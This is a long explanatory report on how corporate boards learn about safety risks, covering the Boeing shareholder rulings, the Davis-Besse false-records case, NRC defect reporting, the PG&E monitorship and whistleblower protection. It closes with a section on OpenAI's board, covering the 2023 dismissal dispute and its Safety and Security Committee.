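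Boeing said it was "disappointed", according to Fox Business' *Shareholders may pursue 737 MAX claims against Boeing board, court rules*. Brian Quinn, a law professor, told the outlet that a trial was very unlikely because the directors would want to settle and their insurance would probably pay. The case settled that November for $237.5 million. The money went to Boeing, and Exame reports that the directors' insurers paid it. No court heard live witnesses on the allegations.

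### The 2026 ruling

By the time of the door plug accident, Boeing had the reporting system described earlier, so the shareholders argued that the directors had ignored the information it produced. They gave 95 pages of examples from board papers.

On 13 August 2026, Zurn dismissed the Boeing shareholders' suit. She found that the shareholders' own account described an attentive board, and that none of the reports revealed continuing violations of the law or a danger that required the directors to act. She warned that treating every report as a red flag would turn thorough reporting into "evidence of disloyalty". The company's earlier reforms became the best evidence of the directors' good faith. That was almost the reverse of a theory that Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) had described before the decision, that a company should face stiffer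 liability if it reforms and then fails again.

The shareholders also argued that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. They relied on a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company that had a mine explosion the year before. In that case, shareholders alleged that a dominant chief executive had knowingly broken mine safety laws to save money. Zurn found nothing similar at Boeing, where managers had repeatedly postponed production increases. In 2022, for example, they moved the target of 38 aircraft a month from the end of that year to mid-2023.

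The ruling may not be final. *Pension Funds Appeal Boeing Safety Suit To Del. High Court* (Corso, 2026) reported on 18 November that three state pension funds had asked the Delaware Supreme Court to revive the case. Zurn had recently joined that court when she ruled, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* (Nelles, Traps and colleagues), but judges do not normally hear appeals against their own rulings.

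Directors who defeat an oversight claim can still face other lawsuits. A federal court in Virginia has refused to dismiss claims over what Boeing told investors about its safety oversight. Those claims depend on whether the statements were misleading, so a director who monitored safety in good faith could still be liable for misleading statements about that oversight.

### When does a worsening indicator become a red flag?

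Under the 2026 ruling, a bad safety figure is a red flag only if it reached the directors and was closely related to the harm that followed. It must also have shown that the company was breaking the law or otherwise heading for serious harm, so clearly that ignoring it would imply a conscious disregard of duty.

The table applies this reasoning to the invented chemical company. No court has decided these cases, so the answers are only predictions.

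| What the directors learn | Is it a red flag? |
|---|---|
| Valve failures have risen from 12 to 16 out of 80, and managers are repairing the valves | Probably not |
| Failures have not fallen for three years, despite new training and repair plans | Probably not, if managers are still trying new remedies |
| A regulator has opened an investigation, but the board paper does not give its subject | Probably not |
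| A valve has stuck and a vessel has burst, and the company's other plants use the same valves | Probably |
| A regulator has ruled that running with stuck valves is illegal, and managers want to continue until the end of the year | Almost certainly |

The second row resembles Boeing's persistent problem with wrongly certified work, which Zurn did not treat as a red flag because managers were still trying to fix it. This makes sense for a court looking for bad faith, since a board that keeps receiving new plans may honestly believe that one of them will work. A director who wants to prevent an accident should be harder to satisfy, because a new plan may not fix the problem.

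As the third row shows, Boeing's directors perversely benefited in court because their compliance reports did not make clear what the FAA was investigating. If a director had asked and learned that the FAA was concerned about missing removal records, the same reports would have been much stronger evidence against the board. Directors who deliberately avoid asking risk acting in bad faith, but shareholders would struggle to prove why nobody asked.

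The outcome can also depend on whether a court considers warnings separately or together. Zurn set aside the reports on debris left inside aircraft, unapproved parts and poor control of tools because the shareholders had not linked any of them to the missing bolts. An engineer might see a pattern in these reports, since each suggests workers were not following production rules.

Suppose that 5% of factories have poor discipline, and that each of five warning signs appears in 80% of those factories but in only 30% of the others. One sign raises the probability that a factory has poor discipline from 5% to 12%. If the signs are independent, all five together raise it to 88%. In practice the signs overlap, because an inexperienced workforce can cause several at once. The true figure would therefore be lower, but five signs that are each weak evidence can still be strong evidence together.

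Another Delaware judge has been more willing to combine warnings. Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, describe a 2025 ruling on Regions Bank. The judge held that several warnings could together form a red flag even if none was enough alone, and also treated a former executive's complaint as a red flag. The bank's directors had not ignored the problem, but they had let an illegal practice continue for a year and a half while the bank looked for ways to replace the income. The judge found it reasonable to infer bad faith from that delay.

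Lawyers disagree about how much the Boeing decision changes the law. Yim and colleagues think the decision takes a narrower view of red flags than other recent rulings, though they accept that the facts were different. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) presents the decision as long-standing law. All of these writers work for firms that advise companies, and Nelles and colleagues' firm defended Boeing's directors in the case. The comparison with Regions Bank gives some support to Yim and colleagues' view, but an important difference is that the bank's directors allegedly chose to let known lawbreaking continue.

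### Hazards that no rule covers

Delaware courts distinguish a business risk, which a company takes to make money, from a failure to comply with the law. Directors may decide how much business risk to accept, and judges rarely question a decision made in good faith. But directors may not break the law, even if it would be profitable.

In the 2026 case, Zurn treated Boeing's inexperienced workforce, rework and out-of-sequence production as business matters. All three can lead to safety errors, but having inexperienced workers or repairing a defect is not illegal. Missing removal records were a legal matter because the FAA requires removals to be recorded.

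The distinction between breaking the law and taking a business risk matters most for a new hazard. For example, two plants might put their neighbours in equal danger from a release of poisonous gas. The first stores more of the gas than a regulation allows, while the second uses a newer chemical that no regulation mentions. Engineers tell both boards that the stock is dangerously large, and both boards leave it alone because a smaller stock would slow production. The first board has acted in bad faith because it knowingly let its company break the law, but the second can say that it weighed a business risk.

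Courts treat regulated and unregulated hazards differently because a judge can compare a company's conduct with a regulation, but without one, the judge would have to decide how much safety is worth paying for. Directors therefore face the least legal pressure over hazards that regulators have not yet dealt with.

Directors could still be liable for ignoring a hazard that the government does not regulate. The test for a red flag includes harm to the company as well as lawbreaking, so shareholders could argue that directors ignored a lethal hazard. In a 2022 case about SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had broken into, a Delaware judge noted that no court in the state had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, but he thought it possible in an extreme case. *Marchand* might also help shareholders if a board had no system at all for monitoring its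 company's central danger, but both that case and the 2021 Boeing ruling involved safety that the government already regulated.

### Paperwork and hindsight

One criticism of the oversight duty is that it rewards paperwork. Exame attributes the difference between the two Boeing outcomes to what the board did and recorded before the accidents. Debevoise advises boards to record, at the time, how they engage with the risks reported to them. That is sensible advice, but a board could follow it by adding safety to every agenda and noting that a discussion took place, without learning anything useful.

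This incentive is stronger because shareholders build their initial case from company documents, and a judge may infer that something missing from those documents did not happen, as Zurn did in 2021. A board that had a probing discussion but kept no minutes could look worse than one that sat through a slide show and recorded it carefully.

The reforms at Boeing went beyond paperwork. Its directors received data on real problems, met within a day of the door plug accident, and sent some board members to inspect the factory that month. But the criticism is right that the legal duty is limited, because a court asks whether directors tried in good faith to monitor safety, and they can do so even with poor indicators.

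The usual defence of the doctrine is that courts should not judge safety decisions in hindsight. Wachtell Lipton (2026), another corporate law firm, summarises the standard as requiring a good-faith effort, not omniscience or infallibility. Suppose 100 boards each learn of a fault that has a 1% chance of causing an accident before managers can fix it, and all accept the managers' timetable for the repair. On average, one company will have an accident. Lawyers will find the warning in that company's board papers, where it will look obvious. Nobody will examine the papers of the other 99 boards, which made the same decision.

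Hindsight bias is a good reason not to hold directors liable simply because a risk they accepted led to an accident, but a weaker reason to excuse a board that never asked how large the risk was. A judge can check whether directors requested an estimate, and what it was, without relying on what happened later. Delaware courts would still treat most failures to ask as negligence at worst.

### The duty to find out in Australia and New Zealand

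Australia and New Zealand require more. Under New Zealand's Health and Safety at Work Act 2015, and under similar laws in most of Australia, an "officer" of a company must exercise due diligence to make sure that it meets its safety duties. Officers include non-executive directors as well as the chief executive. They must take reasonable steps to:

- keep their knowledge of health and safety up to date
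- understand the company's operations and the hazards that come with them
- make sure that the company has, and uses, the resources and processes to control those hazards
- make sure that information about incidents and hazards reaches the company and gets a timely response
- verify that these resources and processes are in place and in use.

New Zealand law differs most from Delaware law in requiring officers to take reasonable steps to check even when managers' reports look good. In Delaware, directors can usually rely on those reports unless they see a red flag. A New Zealand prosecutor doesn't have to prove bad faith, because the test is what a reasonable officer would have done in the same position. A breach is a crime, so the case doesn't depend on shareholders suing or the company losing money. New Zealand also bars insurance against the fines.

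In 2024, a New Zealand court convicted Tony Gibson, the former chief executive of Ports of Auckland, of failing to exercise due diligence. A container had fallen from a crane and killed a worker, Pala'amo Kalati, during a night shift in August 2020. The port had rules to keep workers away from operating cranes, but the court found that the port had not adequately controlled the danger in practice. Gibson's lawyers argued that the head of a large organisation had to rely on the managers and specialists below him. The court accepted that he could delegate work, but held that he still had to check that the systems were effective. It later fined him NZ$130,000.

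The case is a better guide for chief executives than for non-executive directors. Gibson ran the port, with more power over its daily work than any outside director, and the law takes an officer's role into account. But a non-executive director has the same basic duty. In the relief valve example, a Delaware court would probably not hold a director liable for accepting the "98% complete" figure, but a New Zealand prosecutor could ask what that director had done to find out whether the valves worked.

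## What regulators can do when boards are poorly informed

Prosecutions like Gibson's usually follow a death, but regulators also have tools they can use earlier. Each addresses a different reason a board may be poorly informed. Fining a company for false records, for example, doesn't help if managers keep accurate records but never show them to the directors.

| Failure | Tool | Who tells whom, and when | Penalty | Easiest way round it |
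|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records are false | Accuracy rule for US nuclear companies | The company tells the NRC the truth in every submission and required record | Fines, or prosecution for deliberate lies | Decide that an awkward fact is not significant enough to volunteer |
| News of a dangerous defect stops below the top | US duty to report nuclear defects | Staff tell a director or senior officer, who tells the NRC | Personal fines for knowingly keeping quiet | Tell only the officer, or never write the defect down |
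| Directors can't check what managers say | Publication of results | The regulator tells everyone, after each inspection or quarter | None | Keep the problem from the regulator too |
| Warnings reach only the chief executive | Meetings between regulator and board | The regulator tells directors, when it has concerns | None for the meeting itself | Let the chief executive do the talking |
| The board never reviews its safeguards | UK rule on material controls | The board tells shareholders, once a year | None if the board explains why it did not comply | Leave the safeguard off the list of material controls |
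| Nobody trusts the company's progress reports | Imposed monitor | The monitor tells a court or regulator, for a fixed term | Tougher terms or a new prosecution | Improve only what the monitor covers |
| Employees fear speaking up | Whistleblower protection | The employee tells a manager or regulator, at any time | Reinstatement and compensation after a reprisal | Punish people in ways they can't prove |

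### False records at Davis-Besse

The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), usually cited as 10 CFR 50.9, requires everything an American nuclear company tells the agency, and the records the agency makes it keep, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". Most of the agency's inspection findings don't lead to fines. But its policy makes exceptions for violations that are wilful or may impede its oversight, so it can fine a company for a false statement even if nothing at the plant has broken.

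The best-known case is Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio run by FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC). The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which leaves deposits where it leaks and can eat through steel. According to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005), staff cleaned and inspected only part of the reactor vessel's lid in spring 2000 but recorded that they had removed the deposits and inspected all of it. They also closed at least three reports of heavy deposits without finding the leak. The company restarted the reactor on 18 May.

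In August 2001 the NRC asked companies about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lids of such reactors. FENOC's two replies were incomplete and inaccurate. NRC staff wanted to shut Davis-Besse immediately, but senior officials overrode them and let it run until 16 February 2002, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). On 5 March workers found a football-sized cavity in the lid. It had not caused an accident, but corrosion had almost destroyed one of the three barriers between the fuel and the outside world. The NRC concluded that it would have shut the reactor at once if it had known about the leak.

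The NRC fined FENOC $5.45 million, the largest fine in the agency's history, and the company paid in full. Of this, $5 million was for running the reactor with a leak. The legal maximum for that violation was about $75 million, but the NRC took into account how much the long shutdown had already cost. The fines for the two deliberate breaches of the accuracy rule came to $230,000, which a reactor earning $500,000 a day would make in about 11 hours. NRC policy would have doubled these fines because the agency had found the problem itself and had to push FENOC to correct it, but a cap of one day's maximum for each violation cancelled the increase.

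The criminal case was more expensive. In January 2006 FENOC agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to keep the reactor running, according to EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC*. FENOC could not pass the cost on to its customers. It said it accepted full responsibility for failing to communicate accurately with the NRC.

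Prosecutors also tried two of the plant's engineers and an outside contractor. Juries convicted the engineers, David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko, and acquitted the contractor. According to the Department of Justice, the false material in Geisen's case included photographs with captions that wrongly indicated good conditions for inspecting the lid. He received four months of home confinement, three years of probation and a $7,500 fine. Geisen maintained that he had not known the statements were false. A panel of NRC judges later accepted this and lifted the agency's separate ban on his working in the industry, although his conviction stood. The court and the regulator disagreed about what one engineer knew, and it will usually be harder to prove what a director, further from the work, knew.

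The accuracy rule protects the regulator, and directors benefit only indirectly. A manager who gives the board a false summary doesn't break the rule unless the falsehood also appears in a submission or a required record. But directors can ask to see what the company has told the NRC and compare it with their board papers. If the two accounts differ, the one sent to the NRC is probably more reliable, because the company can be penalized for lying to the regulator.

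The rule is weaker on facts a company would have to volunteer. A company must tell the NRC within two working days of identifying information as having a significant implication for public safety, but the rule does not require it to report information its managers have not identified as significant.

A later dispute at Davis-Besse shows how uncertain this can be. FENOC had commissioned a new analysis of the damage from a contractor. In February 2007 the company told the NRC that it was opening an internal report because of a letter from its insurer that mentioned the analysis (NRC, 2007). The NRC asked in its *Demand for Information* (2007) what the company had done after receiving the contractor's work. FENOC replied that one of its letters might have wrongly suggested that it endorsed the whole analysis, part of which conflicted with its own account of the causes. A company may honestly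 consider a report insignificant because it thinks the report is wrong, while its regulator would want to see the report because the company disagrees with it.

### A director's own duty to report defects

Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, codified in the U.S. Code as *Compliance with safety regulations* (2022), places a personal reporting duty on directors and responsible officers of companies that build, own, operate or supply parts for nuclear plants. They must notify the NRC immediately if they obtain information that reasonably indicates a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, or a breach of NRC rules relating to such a hazard, unless they actually know that the agency has been adequately informed.

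The detailed procedure is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), known as Part 21:

1. The clock starts when someone completes the document that first identifies the possible defect.
2. The company has 60 days to work out whether the defect could create a substantial safety hazard. If it needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report.
3. Within five working days of finishing the evaluation, the company must tell a director or responsible officer about any reportable defect.
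4. That person must notify the NRC within two days and send a written report within 30.

The NRC could therefore receive the first notice about ten weeks after someone completes the paperwork that starts the time limit, and later if nobody completes it.

Step 3 is unusual because it requires the company to send bad news upwards. But its value to a board is limited because the company can inform either a director or a responsible officer. A responsible officer can be a vice-president, so the company can comply by telling one executive and no non-executive directors. A director who hears about the defect may let someone else notify the NRC but remains responsible for the notification.

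A director who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC faces a civil fine. The basic maximum is $100,000 per violation per day before adjustment for inflation, according to the agency's enforcement manual. Deliberate violations of Part 21 can also be crimes. Under Part 21, as under Delaware's oversight duty, a director who carelessly misses the significance of a report faces little risk of liability.

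Operating plants also have an exception. Since 1991, a plant's operator has been able to satisfy Part 21 by evaluating defects and reporting them under the NRC's separate rules for safety events, which have a different threshold. If one of a plant's two emergency pumps fails because of a manufacturing defect but the other still works, the plant has not lost a safety function and may have no event to report. Section 206 would still require a report if the defect could create a substantial hazard, and operators of other plants with the same pump would want to know about it.

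The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011) found that the operators of at least 28% of American reactors did not, as standard practice, report defects that fell below the threshold for event reports. NRC staff had identified 24 event reports over ten months that described apparent Part 21 defects but had not been filed under that rule. Defects reported under neither rule are more worrying, because the NRC may never hear of them, but the auditors could not count them. The NRC's routine inspections did not cover Part 21 reporting, and the agency had not fined a plant operator for a reporting lapse in at least eight years.

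The auditors recommended changing Part 21 to match the law. The NRC stopped work on a new rule in 2016 and instead issued guidance endorsing a method from the industry's trade association. Baker (2018), writing for the inspector general in *Status of Recommendations*, accepted the guidance in place of a rule and closed the audit. The exception for operating plants was still in the regulations in June 2026.

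### Publishing results

When a regulator publishes its results, directors can read them without depending on managers to pass them on. The NRC publishes the colour-coded indicators and inspection findings described earlier, so a director who hears that a plant had "a good year with the regulator" can check the claim in a few minutes. Publication is most useful when managers withhold results or frame them favourably, because managers can't edit what the regulator publishes.

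A regulator's public results don't help a poorly informed board when the regulator has missed the problem too. The report on the Davis-Besse nuclear plant by GAO (2004), the audit office of the US Congress, includes a picture of rust and boric acid on the reactor's lid. Someone had shown the picture to the resident inspector of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but the NRC did not act on it. A director who looked up the plant's public results before the shutdown would have been falsely reassured.

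Some experimental evidence on the effect of publishing ratings comes from hospitals. In 2001, a group of employers in Wisconsin published ratings of 24 local hospitals. Judith Hibbard, a health policy researcher, and two colleagues then randomly assigned the state's other hospitals to receive either a private report or no report. The publicly rated hospitals afterwards did more work to improve in the rated areas than either of the other groups. This suggests that publishing ratings prompts more improvement work than private feedback alone. But the 24 hospitals were not chosen at random, and the researchers measured hospitals' efforts rather than what their directors knew.

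### Regulators in the boardroom

At Peach Bottom, the NRC and INPO sent their warnings to a chief executive who also chaired the board. A regulator can avoid this problem by talking to the other directors directly.

British nuclear regulation gives the regulator one way to learn of safety disagreements it may need to raise with a board. One of the 36 standard conditions that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches to each nuclear site licence requires the company to have a nuclear safety committee, including independent members, and to send ONR the committee's minutes. If the company intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell ONR and explain why. Executives can still overrule the committee, but ONR can then ask the directors whether they knew about the disagreement.

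At major chemical sites, inspectors can ask senior leaders the leadership questions described earlier and compare their answers with conditions at the plant. If they find a breach of the law, they can order the company to correct it or to stop the dangerous work. Ignoring such an order is a crime. Directors can also be prosecuted if a company's safety offence happened with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect.

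These powers concern the hazard rather than the board's knowledge of it. No general rule requires ONR or HSE to brief every director, or requires directors to invite them. Even in a meeting with an inspector, the board may hear criticism without learning how serious it is if the chief executive introduces the inspector, answers the directors' questions and promises an action plan. The "demand for positivity" that HSE found in its review of failed organisations would make this worse.

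Non-executive directors could meet the inspector without executives present and ask which problem at the site worries the inspectorate most. This would take about an hour a year. The risk is that directors treat the regulator as their safety department, even though inspectors see only a sample of the plant.

### The UK's annual statement on controls

A board can also be poorly informed because it has never asked for evidence that the company's safeguards work. A change to the UK Corporate Governance Code addresses this for companies listed in London. For financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, the annual report should describe how the board reviewed the company's controls and declare whether the "material" ones were effective on the balance sheet date. It should also describe any that were not effective and what the company is doing about them.

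The code covers operational as well as financial controls, so a chemical company could reasonably treat its pressure relief valves, or the system for testing them, as a material control. Its directors would then need to know how many valves work. The familiar "98% complete" figure would not support a declaration that the valves were effective.

But each board decides which controls are material and could list only financial ones. The declaration also covers only the state of the controls at the year's end. If 16 of 80 valves fail in June and staff repair them by 31 December, the board may be able to declare the control effective even though the plant was in danger for months. The code doesn't require an outsider to check the declaration, and a company may depart from the provision if it explains why.

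Companies whose financial year matches the calendar year will publish their first declarations in 2027, so nobody yet knows whether boards will use them for safety. A useful early test would be to count how many companies with major hazards list any process safety control as material, and how many report that such a control failed.

### What a monitor did at PG&E

If a company has misled people before, a court or regulator may not want to rely on its account of its own recovery. BP accepted an independent expert after Texas City, but a court imposed one on the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E).

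A PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno in 2010, killing eight people. In 2016 a jury convicted the company of breaking pipeline safety law and obstructing the investigation. In January 2017 a judge sentenced it to five years of probation under an independent monitor, who at first concentrated on gas. In November 2018 a PG&E power line started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of Paradise and killed 85 people. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

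William Alsup, the judge by then in charge of the probation, extended the monitor's work to wildfires. He also ordered PG&E's directors to visit Paradise and San Bruno, and told a board committee to track the clearing of trees near power lines and report to the full board. The monitor's inspectors went to look at the trees and found that contractors had missed many they should have cut, and that the company's records were unreliable. PG&E's directors could not have learned this from a report on how many miles of line the contractors had completed.

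When PG&E's five-year probation ended in January 2022, Alsup wrote that the court had failed to rehabilitate the company. By his count, PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires in that time, and 113 people had died. PG&E said that it had become safer and had more to do. Most of the deaths occurred in 2017 and 2018, before the monitor's work covered wildfires, so they are weak evidence of how well he monitored wildfire safety and better evidence that the court had defined his job too narrowly. BP's reforms were also too narrow, since they covered refineries and the next disaster was at a well.

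The Davis-Besse plant recovered better. Outsiders assessed it 20 times after the restart, and by 2009 the NRC was satisfied with the results. In 2010 staff found new cracks in nozzles on the replacement lid, this time before the acid had seriously damaged the steel.

Settlements can also change a board without appointing a monitor. Boeing's 2021 settlement with shareholders required at least three directors with expertise in fields such as aviation, engineering or product safety, and separated the jobs of chairman and chief executive, as Zurn records. In another settlement that year, over problems with suppliers, the FAA set a penalty of about $27 million and offered to reduce it to $17 million if Boeing completed certain corrective actions. The possible saving of about $10 million gave managers a reason to finish the work, but also to declare it finished too soon.

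### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees often know about a problem long before a regulator or monitor finds it. American law lets nuclear workers complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days if their employer punishes them for raising a safety concern. They must show that the concern contributed to the punishment. To defend itself, the employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. An employee who wins can get the job back, along with lost pay and damages, and the NRC can separately fine the company.

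A similar law, passed in 2000, covers aviation workers but gives them only 90 days to complain. It originally applied to airlines and their contractors, and Congress extended it to aircraft manufacturers after the 737 MAX crashes.

Whistleblower protection laws help employees after a reprisal, which may be too late for someone with a mortgage who expects a case to take years. They also don't ensure that the employee's message reaches the board. The Columbia letter writers sent theirs directly to directors and chose to stay anonymous even though the law protected them.

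A regulator may also refer a complaint back to the company. When employees complained about the restart at Columbia in 2005, the NRC put five concerns to Energy Northwest and relied largely on the company's inquiries to close them, as Johnson recorded. This can be efficient because the company has the documents and staff, but it can frighten people who went to the regulator to avoid their managers. The Japanese authorities went further and gave Tokyo Electric the name of the inspector who had reported the cracks in its reactors.

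Regulators can check some complaints themselves. In another Columbia case, someone alleged that security officers had received no formal training in testing the plant's intrusion alarms. NRC inspectors confirmed the allegation during a routine inspection. The agency treated it as a "non-cited violation", which carries no fine.

People who took part in the wrongdoing have the least protection. Siemaszko, the convicted engineer at Davis-Besse, complained that FENOC had fired him for being a whistleblower. According to the Department of Justice (2008), a government investigator testified that Siemaszko had admitted lying to the NRC and that this was why he lost his job. The Department of Labor dismissed his complaint. It would make little sense to reward someone for reporting his own lie only after it came to light, but the law gives people who falsify records little reason to come forward early,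 even though they usually know the most about them.

### Why the evidence is weak

It is hard to find good evidence that any of these tools made directors better informed or plants safer. The clearest case is Boeing, whose directors received regular safety reports after the 2021 settlement, but a door plug still came off an aircraft. The reports may still have helped, since nobody knows how many other faults they helped to fix.

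Counting penalties doesn't show much about how companies behaved. The NRC issued 73 of the more serious types of enforcement action in 2024 and 71 in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). A steady number could mean that companies behaved much the same, or that they behaved worse while inspectors checked less.

Comparing a company before and after an intervention is also misleading, because regulators tend to intervene when results are at their worst. Suppose many plants each average four releases a year, and a regulator appoints a monitor at every plant that has eight or more in a year. Under the Poisson model used earlier, those plants will average 8.7 releases in that year and four in the next, even if the monitors do nothing. The regulator could easily conclude, wrongly, that monitors cut releases by more than half.

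At Davis-Besse, there is also no way to tell how much each change contributed to the recovery, because so much changed at once. The plant was shut down for two years and got a new reactor lid, new managers, outside assessors and closer inspection. Its owner paid fines, and former employees faced trial.

A regulator could run a fairer test cheaply by choosing half of the companies it oversees at random and briefing their non-executive directors in person once a year. Before and after the briefings, it could ask the directors of every company to name their worst-performing plant and its most serious unresolved problem. Comparing the two groups' answers would show whether briefings improve what directors know. Showing that they prevent major accidents would take far longer because, as discussed earlier, such accidents are rare.

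### Do penalties make people hide problems?

Companies often object that fines and publicity make people less candid, as nuclear operators did about the NRC's old public scores. The objection has some merit. Suppose a regulator fines a company $200,000 for a fault, even if the company reports it. If managers hide the fault, there is a 10% chance that inspectors will find it and impose a $1 million fine. On average, hiding it costs $100,000 (0.1 × $1 million), half as much as reporting it.

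The regulator can change this by waiving the $200,000 fine when the company reports the fault itself. Reporting then brings no fine, while hiding the fault still costs $100,000 on average. The objection is therefore a good reason not to punish people for bad news, but a poor reason not to punish them for concealing it. The NRC's policy reflects this difference by giving companies credit for finding their own problems, although the cap on fines weakened the policy's effect at Davis-Besse.

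Since 1976, American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before the aviation regulator, the FAA, sees them. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA usually won't impose a penalty, even if it learns about the violation from another source. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

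Denmark provides stronger evidence that fear of punishment keeps people from reporting mistakes. In 2001 it passed a law that let air traffic controllers report their mistakes confidentially and without penalty. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Mistakes can't have become 60 times more common, so most of the increase must have been incidents that controllers would previously have kept to themselves. The increase doesn't show that flying became safer, because that depends on what managers did with the reports.

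Confidential reports can still be published. NASA puts many of those it receives in a public database after removing anything that identifies the writer. A board could receive its company's reports in the same form. Hiding the writer's identity is harder at a single plant, where only three people may know how to do a particular job and their colleagues can guess which of them wrote the report.

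## What AI developers' boards are told about safety

Directors of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also learn about safety mainly from managers. A model may behave dangerously in a test that only a few researchers understand, on computers that no outsider can see. No industry body sends evaluators to rate each developer the way INPO does for nuclear plants.

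The public knows much more about OpenAI's board than about any other developer's. Its directors dismissed the chief executive in 2023 and he returned within days, two state attorneys general negotiated the board's powers in 2025, and a jury heard sworn testimony from current and former directors in 2026.

### The November 2023 dispute at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and by 2023 the nonprofit's board also controlled the company that built ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also a director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had hindered the board's work, but they gave no examples. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Natasha McCauley,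 left the board.

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that OpenAI's directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the company's start-up investment fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

The journalist Keach Hagey describes one such case in her 2025 book about Altman, in which he told directors in the winter of 2022 that a safety board OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to its GPT-4 model. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. If this is accurate, one request for evidence was enough to correct the statement, but the directors couldn't know how many unchecked statements were also wrong.

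Directors got some information from other executives. Ilya Sutskever testified in 2025 that, while he was chief scientist and a director, he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of his evidence came from a colleague. Within days of Altman's dismissal, Sutskever publicly said he regretted his part in it.

McCauley also gave her account under oath, in recorded testimony that the jury watched in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and owns a competitor, had sued them for allegedly abandoning the company's charitable mission. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, McCauley said directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released a model called GPT-4 Turbo without a safety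 review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo asked an expert witness to assume this was true, so the expert's criticism of such conduct is not evidence that it happened.

Altman defended his honesty under oath (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). When Molo asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). The case was about OpenAI's mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman had kept his directors properly informed.

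OpenAI had already commissioned a review of the dismissal from the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the earlier board, not to concerns about product safety or security. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. Altman said afterwards that he should have handled a disagreement with one director more gracefully.

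The review's findings conflict less with Toner's account than they seem to. A board can dismiss a chief executive because it can't rely on what he says about safety processes, even if it doesn't believe any product is dangerous. The summary does not settle whether Altman's statements about those processes were accurate. Like the Energy Northwest investigation, the review would have been more persuasive if it had publicly addressed the specific claims.

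### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was a member until September, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management. The company announced then that its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major model releases, and that the full board would receive periodic briefings.

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as OpenAI Group, a for-profit company with a public mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove OpenAI Group's directors. The attorneys general of two states reviewed the change and agreed not to oppose it if OpenAI met certain conditions.

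Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same conditions. On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. This is a much stronger formal commitment to safety than Boeing's or BP's directors had.

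The committee's access to information is weaker than its power over releases:

| Route | What directors can get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings from company leaders | Safety evaluations for major releases | Managers choose the contents |
| The chair's right to attend OpenAI Group's board meetings | That board's regular papers, and anything else it receives about safety and security | If managers don't tell that board, the chair doesn't hear either |
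| The nonprofit's right to OpenAI Group's staff, research and models | Answers directly from the people who run the tests | Directors need to know what to ask, and have time to ask it |

The right to call on staff is the most valuable because it lets directors bypass senior managers. If the nonprofit and the company disagree about what help the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides.

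Neither state's conditions specify how often managers must brief the committee, which results they must include or how soon they must report an incident. Under the California agreement, by contrast, senior company figures will be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified on 12 May 2026 that it had twice formally requested that a release be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers propose, but he did not explain why it had asked for the delays. He said nobody had pushed back, which may be because managers respect the committee or because it has asked only for short delays.

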